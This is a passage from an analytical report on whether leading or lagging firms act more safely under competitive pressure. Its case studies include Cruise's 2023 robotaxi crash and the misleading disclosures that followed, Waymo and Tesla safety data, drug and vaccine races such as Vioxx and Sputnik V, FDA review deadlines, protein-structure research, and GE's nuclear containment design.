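On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's software would have let it go as far as 100 feet. According to the engineer Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the software misread the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault. The woman survived with serious injuries.

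Early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the human driver, who had fled. To correct them, Cruise's executives told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the head of communications discussed whether to correct the press statement or show reporters the full video, and decided against both.

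That day Cruise met federal and state regulators. Its staff played or tried to play the full video, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging. They had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. According to Luu, safety and engineering staff asked that afternoon about taking the fleet off the road, and Vogt and the chief operating officer refused.

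On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the firm's investigation (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*), and the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The following month GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing growing competition and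 the time and money needed to expand.

### Was Cruise in too much of a hurry?

The link to Waymo is weaker in Cruise's case than in Uber's. Pulling over is a sensible precaution after most collisions, but Cruise's software wrongly did so with a person under the car. Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether Cruise had tested the manoeuvre properly, because its brief excluded the safety of the cars. An engineering firm analyzed the crash, but it had limited time and could not evaluate the whole design.

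Cruise was expanding quickly: it was preparing services in several American cities and had looked at Japan and Dubai. In August 2023, days after California allowed it to expand in San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state asked it to halve its fleet there. A pause in October would have interrupted the expansion, which gave Vogt a reason to refuse one.

But the executives' messages from that night are about hostile news coverage. One wrote that the company was "under siege", and another worried about getting "walloped by media and enemies". A company with no competitor might have reacted the same way. If the race did matter, the case supports Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that nearly level rivals are dangerous, but offers little evidence about laggards. Vogt also misjudged what would delay Cruise the most. An honest briefing and a short pause would probably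 have set the company back by weeks or months, whereas the suspension ended its driverless service in California for good.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes far more safety data than its rivals. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. Compared with human drivers, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,025, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

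Waymo counts all its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, divides them by the miles driven, and compares the result with the rate for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The human rate is hard to measure because people often don't report minor bumps, while a robotaxi company records nearly all of them. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo (2023) suggested counting only the kinds of crash that people normally report to the police. Its cars had two such crashes in their first million driverless miles.

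Over their first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's account of a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the same research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. The record has held up as the company has grown, with Waymo (2026) reporting 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles to March 2026.

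Waymo produces these figures itself, although the journal's reviewers checked the earlier study and Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on some of the research. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the worst crashes are rare, as Quartz (2026) points out. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles, which is too few to conclude much about deaths alone.

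The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But most of these objections concern the size of Waymo's advantage, and Waymo would still have an advantage if the true reduction were much smaller than 82%.

The figures compare Waymo with human drivers rather than with other companies, which is the more serious problem for judging leaders against laggards. Cruise also said that its cars crashed less often than human drivers, and no comparison of the two companies uses the same cities, roads and definitions. Waymo's data show that the leader became safe, but not that a laggard at the same stage would have been more dangerous.

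### Recalls and school buses

Waymo has recalled its software several times. The first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. Later recalls followed a collision with a utility pole and a series of collisions with gates and chains. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so it costs much less than a recall of ordinary cars.

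Waymo's most troubling recall concerns school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations, including several after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools when children were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo declined.

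In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA opened another investigation. Neither case overturns the crash figures, since the bus violations had not injured anyone when Waymo announced the recall. But a company could have an excellent overall record and still be careless about a particular danger. The Ford Pinto, for example, had an ordinary death rate but an exposed fuel tank.

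### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, for a small group of invited passengers. Tesla was very rich and sold far more cars than Waymo, but it was years behind Waymo in driverless service. In Austin, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each robotaxi to watch the road and stop the car if necessary. In the San Francisco area, where Tesla lacked the permits to carry passengers in driverless cars, the employee sat in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no employee on board.

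The human monitors were an expensive precaution, since robotaxis are meant to avoid paying a driver. So Tesla, although behind, did not remove people as quickly as it could have. But it may have kept the monitors simply because its software was not yet good enough to do without them.

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA, probably over less than a million miles. Comparing this with Waymo's record, which looks better, would be unfair to both companies. The 14 include minor collisions that people would rarely report and some that may have been other drivers' fault, but Tesla's safety monitors may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused on its own.

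Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of each crash as confidential business information, while Waymo's descriptions are public. In August 2025, NHTSA also began asking why Tesla had reported many crashes involving its driver-assistance systems months late. Tesla said the delays came from a data problem that it had fixed.

The evidence that trailing Waymo changed Tesla's behaviour is weak. A company that is behind has more to lose from an unflattering comparison, which could explain this secrecy, but Tesla was guarded about its crash data long before it ran a taxi service. It had also chosen years earlier to rely on cameras, without the laser sensors (lidar) that Waymo uses, partly because cameras are cheaper.

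### Money and early habits

Google's wealth might explain Waymo's caution better than Waymo's lead does, but Uber and Cruise also had enough money for a second operator and a safety department. Google's advertising profits could support Waymo for many years without any revenue from taxis. Uber was losing money heavily, yet it spent $2.5 billion on self-driving cars, according to the headline of The Information's *Infighting, ‘Busywork,’ Missed Warnings*. Cruise, which had GM's support, spent four times as much.

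Losing the race threatened Uber more than Google. Kalanick called driverless cars an "existential threat" to Uber, presumably because a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut its fares. Google's main business would have survived if another company had won. In the race models' terms, Uber had higher enmity, since it considered a rival's victory much worse than Google did. This explanation fits Uber's behaviour better than one based on the size of its budget. It fits Cruise less well, because GM could also survive without robotaxis, and did.

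Waymo's early history suggests that it was not careful before it had a lead to protect. Willems (2018), in *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries*, describes dangerous tests at Google in the project's first years, when it had hardly any competitors. In one, Levandowski took a test car onto roads where the software was not supposed to operate. Another car spun off the freeway, and a colleague riding with Levandowski hurt his back. Levandowski looked for shortcuts both at the leader and later at a laggard, so some of the difference between companies may be due to whom they employed.

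Google became more careful while it was still far ahead. Around 2013 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways under human supervision. Cameras showed the employees putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, falling asleep. Google dropped the product and decided to work only on cars that needed no human supervision, which delayed any sales by years. This was five years before the same kind of inattention contributed to Herzberg's death.

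Google's decision to give up an early product is the best evidence in this industry's history that a lead can let a company be more cautious. Uber had not yet started, so Google could give up the product without losing its place. Google may also have had a commercial motive, since a car that needs no driver is worth much more than one that does. By the time the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, Waymo had several competitors and was expanding into new cities. It was still well ahead, and agreeing would have meant giving up only a few hours of driving a day in part of one city, but Waymo kept driving during those hours.

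## Drug and vaccine makers

A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell anything, whereas companies that test driverless cars have largely decided for themselves how much evidence of safety to collect. Leaders and laggards in drug development therefore both have to meet a high safety standard. But the rules still leave many choices to the company, and the pressure of a race can affect them.

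### What the rules leave open

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. In the last, phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally asked for at least two adequate trials before approving a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

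Even a large trial can miss a serious risk. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang explain that phase 3 trials would not normally detect a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a trial gives such a drug to 2,000 people, it will produce two cases on average, and there is about a 14% chance that it will produce none. If the side effect is a common illness such as a heart attack, doctors may blame the two cases on something else. If ten million people later take the drug, it will harm about 10,000 of them.

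A company can reduce this uncertainty by enrolling more patients than the regulator requires or following them for longer. Within limits, it also decides how tightly to control its factories and how soon to tell doctors about a worrying result. Each of these precautions takes time, costs money or reduces sales, so a company with a comfortable lead could take more of them.

### Polio vaccine in 1955

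On 12 April 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. The US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. Five companies could sell it: Eli Lilly, Parke-Davis, Wyeth, Pitman-Moore and Cutter Laboratories. Lilly and Parke-Davis had the most experience, because they had made the vaccine for the large 1954 trial. Cutter was a small family-owned company.

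Salk's process used formaldehyde to kill the virus. Salk had found that the amount of live virus fell at a steady rate, so a company could calculate how long to wait until virtually none remained. If each millilitre starts with ten million live particles and the number falls tenfold every day, after 13 days there should be one live particle in every 1,000 litres, far too few for any test to find.

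But if one particle in a billion sits inside a clump of debris that the formaldehyde cannot penetrate, one live particle remains in every 100 millilitres. About one child in a hundred would then receive live virus in a one-millilitre dose. A test on a 60-millilitre sample would miss the contamination about 55% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened at Cutter. Its filters let through more debris than some other companies' did, and it stored the filtered virus before treating it, which gave clumps time to form. Treanor (2006) notes in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book, that the manufacturers did not fully understand how to inactivate the virus. Cutter's lots had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*.

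The government had also loosened its safety requirements. For the 1954 trial, manufacturers had to produce consecutive lots without live virus, and several laboratories tested each lot. After licensing the vaccine, the government relied mainly on the companies' own tests and did not require them to report failed lots. Cutter had found live virus in some of its lots and thrown them away. Those failures should have cast doubt on the lots that passed.

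About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over ten days in April, and about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* puts the toll at 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Idaho had typically recorded 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and 84 of them came from the vaccine. Some victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from a vaccinated relative or neighbour.

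Wyeth, a much larger company than Cutter, also released some vaccine containing live virus, which epidemiologists linked to a smaller number of paralysis cases. Other manufacturers also had trouble killing the virus consistently, but there was no comparable outbreak among children who received vaccine from Lilly or Parke-Davis. The harm seems to have depended more on a company's experience with the vaccine than on its size, though chance could easily produce this pattern. If two of the five companies had failed at random, the chance that neither was Lilly or Parke-Davis would have been 30%.

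The companies were also probably not hurrying mainly to beat each other. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had agreed to buy large amounts of vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, so the companies had a guaranteed customer. Parents were desperate for the vaccine, and the government wanted to supply it before the summer polio season. Cutter would have faced much of this pressure even as the only manufacturer. The jury in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* later decided that Cutter had not been negligent but had to compensate the victims anyway.

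### Vioxx and its rival

Common painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. In the 1990s several companies developed painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which were supposed to be gentler on the stomach. Celebrex, from Searle and its partner Pfizer, won American approval on 31 December 1998. Merck's rival drug, Vioxx, followed less than five months later, on 20 May 1999. Merck was a rich company with an excellent reputation for science.

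Both sides wanted proof that their drug protected the stomach, to help sell it. In its VIGOR trial, Merck gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks (20 versus 4 in the full data).

Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had done no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not settle the question. To account for the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five, whereas aspirin has generally prevented fewer than half in large trials. But with so few heart attacks, the true ratio of the rate on Vioxx to the rate on naproxen could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 15. At 1.7, naproxen would have had to prevent only about 40%. Merck's explanation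 was therefore possible, but it was the one most favourable to Merck.

A cautious company would have responded to the heart attacks with a new trial designed to measure heart risk, but Merck did not complete one before it withdrew the drug. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA could have pressed for such a trial but only required Merck to add precautions to the label.

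Merck also published incomplete results. Its November 2000 article on VIGOR left out three of the 20 heart attacks because they occurred after a cut-off date. The published results of another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted some deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the ADVANTAGE article's first author later said Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft.

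The answer eventually came from a trial in which Merck tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. This time, Merck compared the drug with a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused roughly 100,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, but this figure is very uncertain because they extrapolated from studies of far fewer patients.

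Vioxx is weak evidence that laggards cut more corners, because the companies behind Celebrex were not much more open. They ran a large trial and published six months of results, which showed fewer ulcers than with older drugs. By then they had the full 12 months of data, which showed no such advantage, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In December 2004 Pfizer stopped a colon trial of Celebrex because patients on the drug had more heart attacks and similar events. Celebrex stayed on the market, and the evidence about its risks is more mixed than the evidence about Vioxx. The difference in harm between the two drugs probably had more to do with their chemistry and doses than with the companies' ethics.

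The competition encouraged Merck to run VIGOR, which revealed the danger years before ordinary reports from doctors could have. But it also gave Merck a financial reason not to accept the result, because Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year and patients could switch to Celebrex.

Economic theory suggests that Merck's wealth and reputation should have made it careful. When it withdrew Vioxx, its shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. But Merck's managers, like Boeing's before the 737 MAX crashes, may not have expected a disaster, because they had an innocent explanation for the warning signs.

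### Sputnik V and the 2020 pledge

On 11 August 2020, Russia became the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine for public use. A state laboratory, the Gamaleya Institute, had tested the vaccine, Sputnik V, on 76 people. If it had caused a serious reaction in one person in a hundred, there would have been a 47% chance that none of the 76 had one.

Russia was behind in testing. Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, had begun trials with tens of thousands of volunteers two weeks earlier, while Gamaleya had yet to start its large trial. By registering the vaccine without waiting for that trial, Russia could claim to have won the race. This resembles the gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a laggard deploys a technology it does not yet fully understand. No independent regulator could block the registration, because the same government developed the vaccine, approved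 it and promoted it abroad.

Russia's approval of Sputnik V in August 2020 was less of a gamble than it looked, because mass vaccination did not begin until December, about when Britain's did. The gamble also turned out fairly well. In February 2021, Gamaleya reported that the vaccine had prevented 91.6% of Covid-19 cases in a trial of about 20,000 people, with no serious side effects attributed to the vaccine. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the data and asked to see more of it. Even if the results are right, Russian officials could not have known them when they approved the vaccine.

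Western companies were also under political pressure to hurry, especially before the American presidential election in November. On 8 September, the chief executives of nine developers promised to seek approval only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The nine were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi (Dyer, *Covid-19*). *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions* (Mezher, 2020) identified AstraZeneca, Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech as the front-runners, so both leaders and laggards signed.

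The signatories probably gave up very little by making the pledge. The FDA had already said in June that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, which a company could hardly show without a large trial. In October it added that, before applying, companies should follow at least half their participants for two months after the last dose. Pfizer's chief executive then said that because of this rule the company would not apply before the third week of November. Pfizer applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised its vaccine three weeks later. The FDA's rule delayed Pfizer by several weeks by requiring a follow-up period that the pledge didn't mention.

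The pledge would have mattered more if the FDA had relaxed its standards. Fierce Biotech described the fear that a company might get emergency authorisation with weaker evidence than the FDA's guidance called for. Every developer would then have been tempted to apply early in case a rival did. Because all the main competitors made the promise publicly, each was less likely to be overtaken for keeping it. However, the pledge had no formal penalties and was never tested in that situation.

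AstraZeneca gave up more time that same week, when it paused its trials after a volunteer became ill. DCAT's *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) explains that the pause allowed an independent committee to review the case. The British trial resumed within days, but the American one did not resume until late October. AstraZeneca was one of the leaders and lost more than a month in its rivals' home market. But such pauses are routine, and regulators would have insisted on a review anyway, so the delay is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved without regulators.

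### When the regulator has to hurry

The FDA can also come under pressure to hurry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has aimed to meet deadlines. It first promised to review most standard applications within 12 months, and later within 10. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which may offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. The average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002, and a study that Grabowski and Wang cite attributes about two-thirds of this fall to the law that introduced the fees.

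*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the deadlines made the FDA's decisions worse. It found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and it compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The sample contained 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006.

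The analysis allowed for each drug's disease, its priority status, the year of submission and the company's previous approvals. It also included the number of drugs the FDA had already approved for the same disease, which helps compare pioneers with followers.

| Later event | Approved just before the deadline | Twice as many earlier drugs for the disease |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | Odds 3.3 times as high | Odds 37% higher |
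| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | No clear difference |
| Safety alerts | About 1.7 times as many | No clear difference |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio behind the dramatic figures in the middle column could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA skimps on the last stages of a rushed review, when its staff consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label.

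FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added these factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. They had an interest in defending their agency, but the data errors they reported are still a serious objection.

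A separate study supports Carpenter and colleagues. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 32% later had a significant safety problem. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that these problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world also approve more drugs at the end of a month or year, though no law requires them to. The title reflects their concern that these drugs are less safe.

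Economists have also disagreed about whether speeding up the whole review makes drugs less safe. *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (Olson 2002) linked the faster reviews of the early 1990s to more reports of serious side effects. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) found a similar link among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs from much the same period and found no clear link in their main analysis. All three studies used reports that doctors and others send to the FDA, which miss many side effects and include some that the drug did not cause.

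Hurried decisions probably do some harm, though nobody has measured it well. The minimum safety standard that leaders and laggards must both meet can also change. Companies that benefit from early approval can lobby for shorter reviews, and a regulator in a hurry may apply the same written rules less thoroughly.

### Are pioneering drugs more dangerous?

A company that sells the first drug of its kind leads in technology. Grabowski and Wang found that novel drugs had more reported harm. The average drug in their data had about 60 reports of serious side effects a year. Controlling for sales, the type of disease and the ages of typical patients, they found that a priority drug had 57 more and a biological drug, made using living cells, had 75 more. According to Grabowski and Wang, *Are novel drugs more risky for patients than less novel drugs?* (Olson, 2004) had reached a similar conclusion.

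This does not mean that pioneers are careless. Many novel drugs treat cancer or AIDS, and very sick patients may accept a dangerous drug because the alternative is worse. The FDA often knows about the danger in advance. In Grabowski and Wang's data, 24% of priority drugs carried a general black-box warning from the start, compared with 5% of standard drugs. Doctors may also be more likely to report side effects from unfamiliar drugs.

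Carpenter and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their data, drugs that entered a crowded market were more likely to need a new black-box warning after approval, as the table shows. Priority drugs were not clearly more likely to need one. The two studies are compatible because Grabowski and Wang counted all reported harm, including expected harm, while a new warning usually reflects a newly discovered risk.

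Followers may do less testing, but there are other possible explanations. When a problem appears in one drug, the FDA may add a warning to every similar drug, which would affect crowded markets most. Carpenter and colleagues also did not control for how many people took each drug. Companies with more previous approvals were no safer. If anything, each earlier approval was associated with about 3% higher odds of a new black-box warning, although this result was borderline. So neither a drug's novelty nor its maker's experience is a reliable sign of a careful firm.

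Waiting seems to help more. Grabowski and Wang estimate that a drug launched in the United States 12 months after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer reports of serious adverse reactions a year than one launched first in the United States. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, also found fewer risks among drugs that had been used abroad for longer. As with the jet airliners that followed the Comet, later users benefited from what was learned when earlier users were harmed. But here the follower was usually a country waiting for the same company's drug rather than a rival company, and a company that waited would lose sales.

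### Racing to publish protein structures

Drug studies rarely show how much effort a company put into a project. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a race in which researchers can measure the quality of the work directly. Biologists compete to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional structure, which they usually work out by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. They deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on several measures of quality. One is resolution, the level of detail the data can show.

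Taking longer over a protein structure can improve it, but another team might publish first and take most of the credit. Hill and Stein reasoned that work on the most important proteins would attract the most competitors and therefore be the most rushed. They estimated each protein's importance by using facts available to the team before it started to predict how often other scientists would cite the work.

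Hill and Stein's data covered 20,434 protein structures, 16,215 of them produced by university and company scientists. Within this smaller group, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The chance that two teams were racing to solve the same structure was about 10% for the important proteins and 6% for the less important ones. Structures typically took 1.8 years to complete, but teams finished the important ones about two and a half months sooner than the less important ones. The important structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

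Important proteins might be harder to study, but allowing for the protein's size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared structures by the same senior scientist, in case less careful scientists choose important proteins. This reduced the gap to about 0.5 standard deviations.

The best evidence comes from the other 4,219 structures, which were produced by structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams set up to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups wrote papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about publishing first. Their important structures were also worse than their unimportant ones, but the gap was much smaller than for other scientists. If complexity affects both kinds of team equally, the difference between the two gaps measures the effect of competition.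 By this estimate, competition made teams finish important structures about four months faster and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

Hill and Stein then described hypothetical projects to scientists from several fields and randomly varied how competitive each one seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

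The study is strong evidence that racing makes people less thorough. It is weaker evidence about whether leaders are more thorough than laggards, because the teams work in secret and usually cannot tell who is ahead. Their situation matches the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which no team knows anyone's capability. In that version, leaders and laggards choose the same level of safety. A team that knew it was a year ahead might well have taken more time.

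Hill and Stein also measured the quality of research rather than harm. A blurred protein structure doesn't injure anyone directly, and later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Solving a structure again usually requires a completely new experiment, costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this repeat work since 1971, much of which the first teams could have saved by slowing down.

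## Nuclear power: reactor vendors, plant operators and state programmes

A reactor accident can harm people many miles away who never bought the plant's electricity, so nuclear power has a larger externality than airlines or car makers do. The main decisions about its safety have been made by vendors, which design and sell reactors, operators, which are mostly electricity companies and run them, and governments, which have also built their own reactors to make material for nuclear weapons. Vendors raced each other for orders and governments raced to build bombs, but operators have hardly raced each other.

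### General Electric and Westinghouse

Four American companies dominated reactor sales in the 1960s. General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse had won 77% of the orders by 1968, and Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering shared the rest. J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows in *Containing the Atom* that the two leaders were close. Westinghouse had built the reactors for the first nuclear submarine and the first large civilian plant, and by 1962 it had a strong claim to be in front. GE had 14,000 people working on nuclear projects by 1959 and was spending more on nuclear research than any other American company, but its most recent order dated from 1961, and local opposition threatened that project.

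In 1963 GE offered to build the whole Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The industry called this a turnkey contract because the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. GE expected to lose money but hoped to show that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse also sold plants on these terms. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) estimated what the contracts cost the two companies.

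| Vendor | Fixed-price reactors, 1962–66 | Cost reported by buyers | Estimated cost to build | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 7 | $773 million | $1,381 million | $608 million |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478 million | $949 million | $471 million |

Montgomery and Quirk call these loss estimates educated guesses at best, but other evidence also suggests that GE and Westinghouse together lost about $1 billion. GE stopped offering turnkey contracts in the United States in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon did the same.

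The two richest vendors therefore spent heavily to win customers quickly. They also increased the size of their reactors much faster than they gained experience. They had run only reactors of about 200 megawatts or less when they began selling 500-megawatt models, then 800, then more than 1,000. Scaling up this way had seemed to work for coal plants, and the vendors allowed large margins for error. Still, a company that wanted to use its lead to be more careful could have waited to see how its 500-megawatt reactors performed before selling one twice the size.

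Montgomery and Quirk point out that turnkey contracts also gave vendors an incentive to choose parts that were cheap to buy but expensive to run, because the buyer paid the running costs. Vendors had the same incentive to choose cheaper safety equipment, as far as the regulator allowed it.

### A smaller containment building

The containment is the sealed structure meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. If a large pipe bursts, the reactor's hot water turns to steam, which raises the pressure in the containment. A conventional "dry" containment is large and strong enough to hold all the steam. GE's "pressure suppression" design forced the steam through a pool of water, which condensed it, so the containment could be smaller. According to NRC training material, the type of containment a plant got depended on when it was built and on a cost-benefit analysis at the time.

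GE's turnkey contracts gave it a strong reason to want a cheaper building, and it used pressure suppression in all seven of its turnkey reactors. The contracts did not lead GE to invent the design, which it had tested by about 1962, before it won the Oyster Creek contract.

By the early 1970s, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had doubts about pressure-suppression containments. In November 1971 a task force was studying how steam might bypass the pool. Hanauer (1971), a senior AEC safety adviser, warned colleagues that one decision had been made at a poorly attended meeting without full discussion. The following September, in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) recommended that the AEC discourage the design and, after perhaps two years' notice, stop accepting it in new applications.

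Hanauer worried most that steam could bypass the pool and put too much pressure on the containment. At Quad Cities 2, one of GE's turnkey reactors, five valves that could let this happen had recently stuck partly open, and their position indicators had failed to show it. A damaged reactor core can also produce a lot of hydrogen, and a given amount makes a more explosive mixture in a smaller space, so operators had to fill GE's smaller containments with inert gas. The AEC had also just decided that GE had misinterpreted its ten-year-old tests by using data that did not apply to accident conditions. The AEC had accepted that interpretation for years. Hanauer was also not convinced that pressure suppression was much cheaper once all the costs were included.

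Joseph Hendrie, another senior AEC official, replied five days later that a ban was attractive in some ways because dry containments had the advantage of "brute simplicity" (Hendrie, 1972). But he wrote that the whole industry had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing course "could well be the end of nuclear power". A ban would, in his view, cast doubt on plants already running and might block others under review. The AEC did not impose a ban.

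Critics later treated this note as proof that the AEC had put the industry ahead of safety. In a letter to a Senate committee, released by the NRC (1980), Hendrie complained that people were misreading his internal notes from those years. He had written them for colleagues who knew the background, and some contained attempts at humour or showed bad temper. But in the 1972 note he gave no technical reason for thinking Hanauer was wrong, and his main argument against a ban was its consequences for the industry.

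GE's design also had a technical defence. The pool would trap some of the radioactive iodine in the steam, although Hanauer found GE's estimate of how much "hard to swallow". The chance of a large release depends on both how often the core melts and how often the containment then fails, so a reactor that is half as likely to melt carries the same risk if its containment is twice as likely to fail. A 1975 government study of one of GE's reactors estimated that its core was relatively unlikely to melt. The NRC, which took over regulation from the AEC that year, responded to Hanauer's concerns in its *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* and continued to license plants with such containments. It later considered improvements, including better hydrogen control and vents to relieve the pressure.

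In 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors with GE's earliest type of pressure-suppression containment melted down. Hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded in the buildings around them. A larger containment might have held the hydrogen for longer, but it might have failed too after days without proper cooling.

### Who was leading when GE chose the design

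When GE adopted pressure suppression, it was one of the two market leaders and one of the richest companies in the industry, but it was nearly level with Westinghouse and short of orders. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a close race discourages caution, although GE did not necessarily see the design as less safe.

Westinghouse used dry containments for its turnkey reactors but later developed its own pressure-suppression design, which used ice to condense the steam. The two laggards in sales, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, kept to large dry containments, which were more conservative. This is weak evidence that they were more careful, because engineering firms often designed the containment and the vendor supplied only the reactor.

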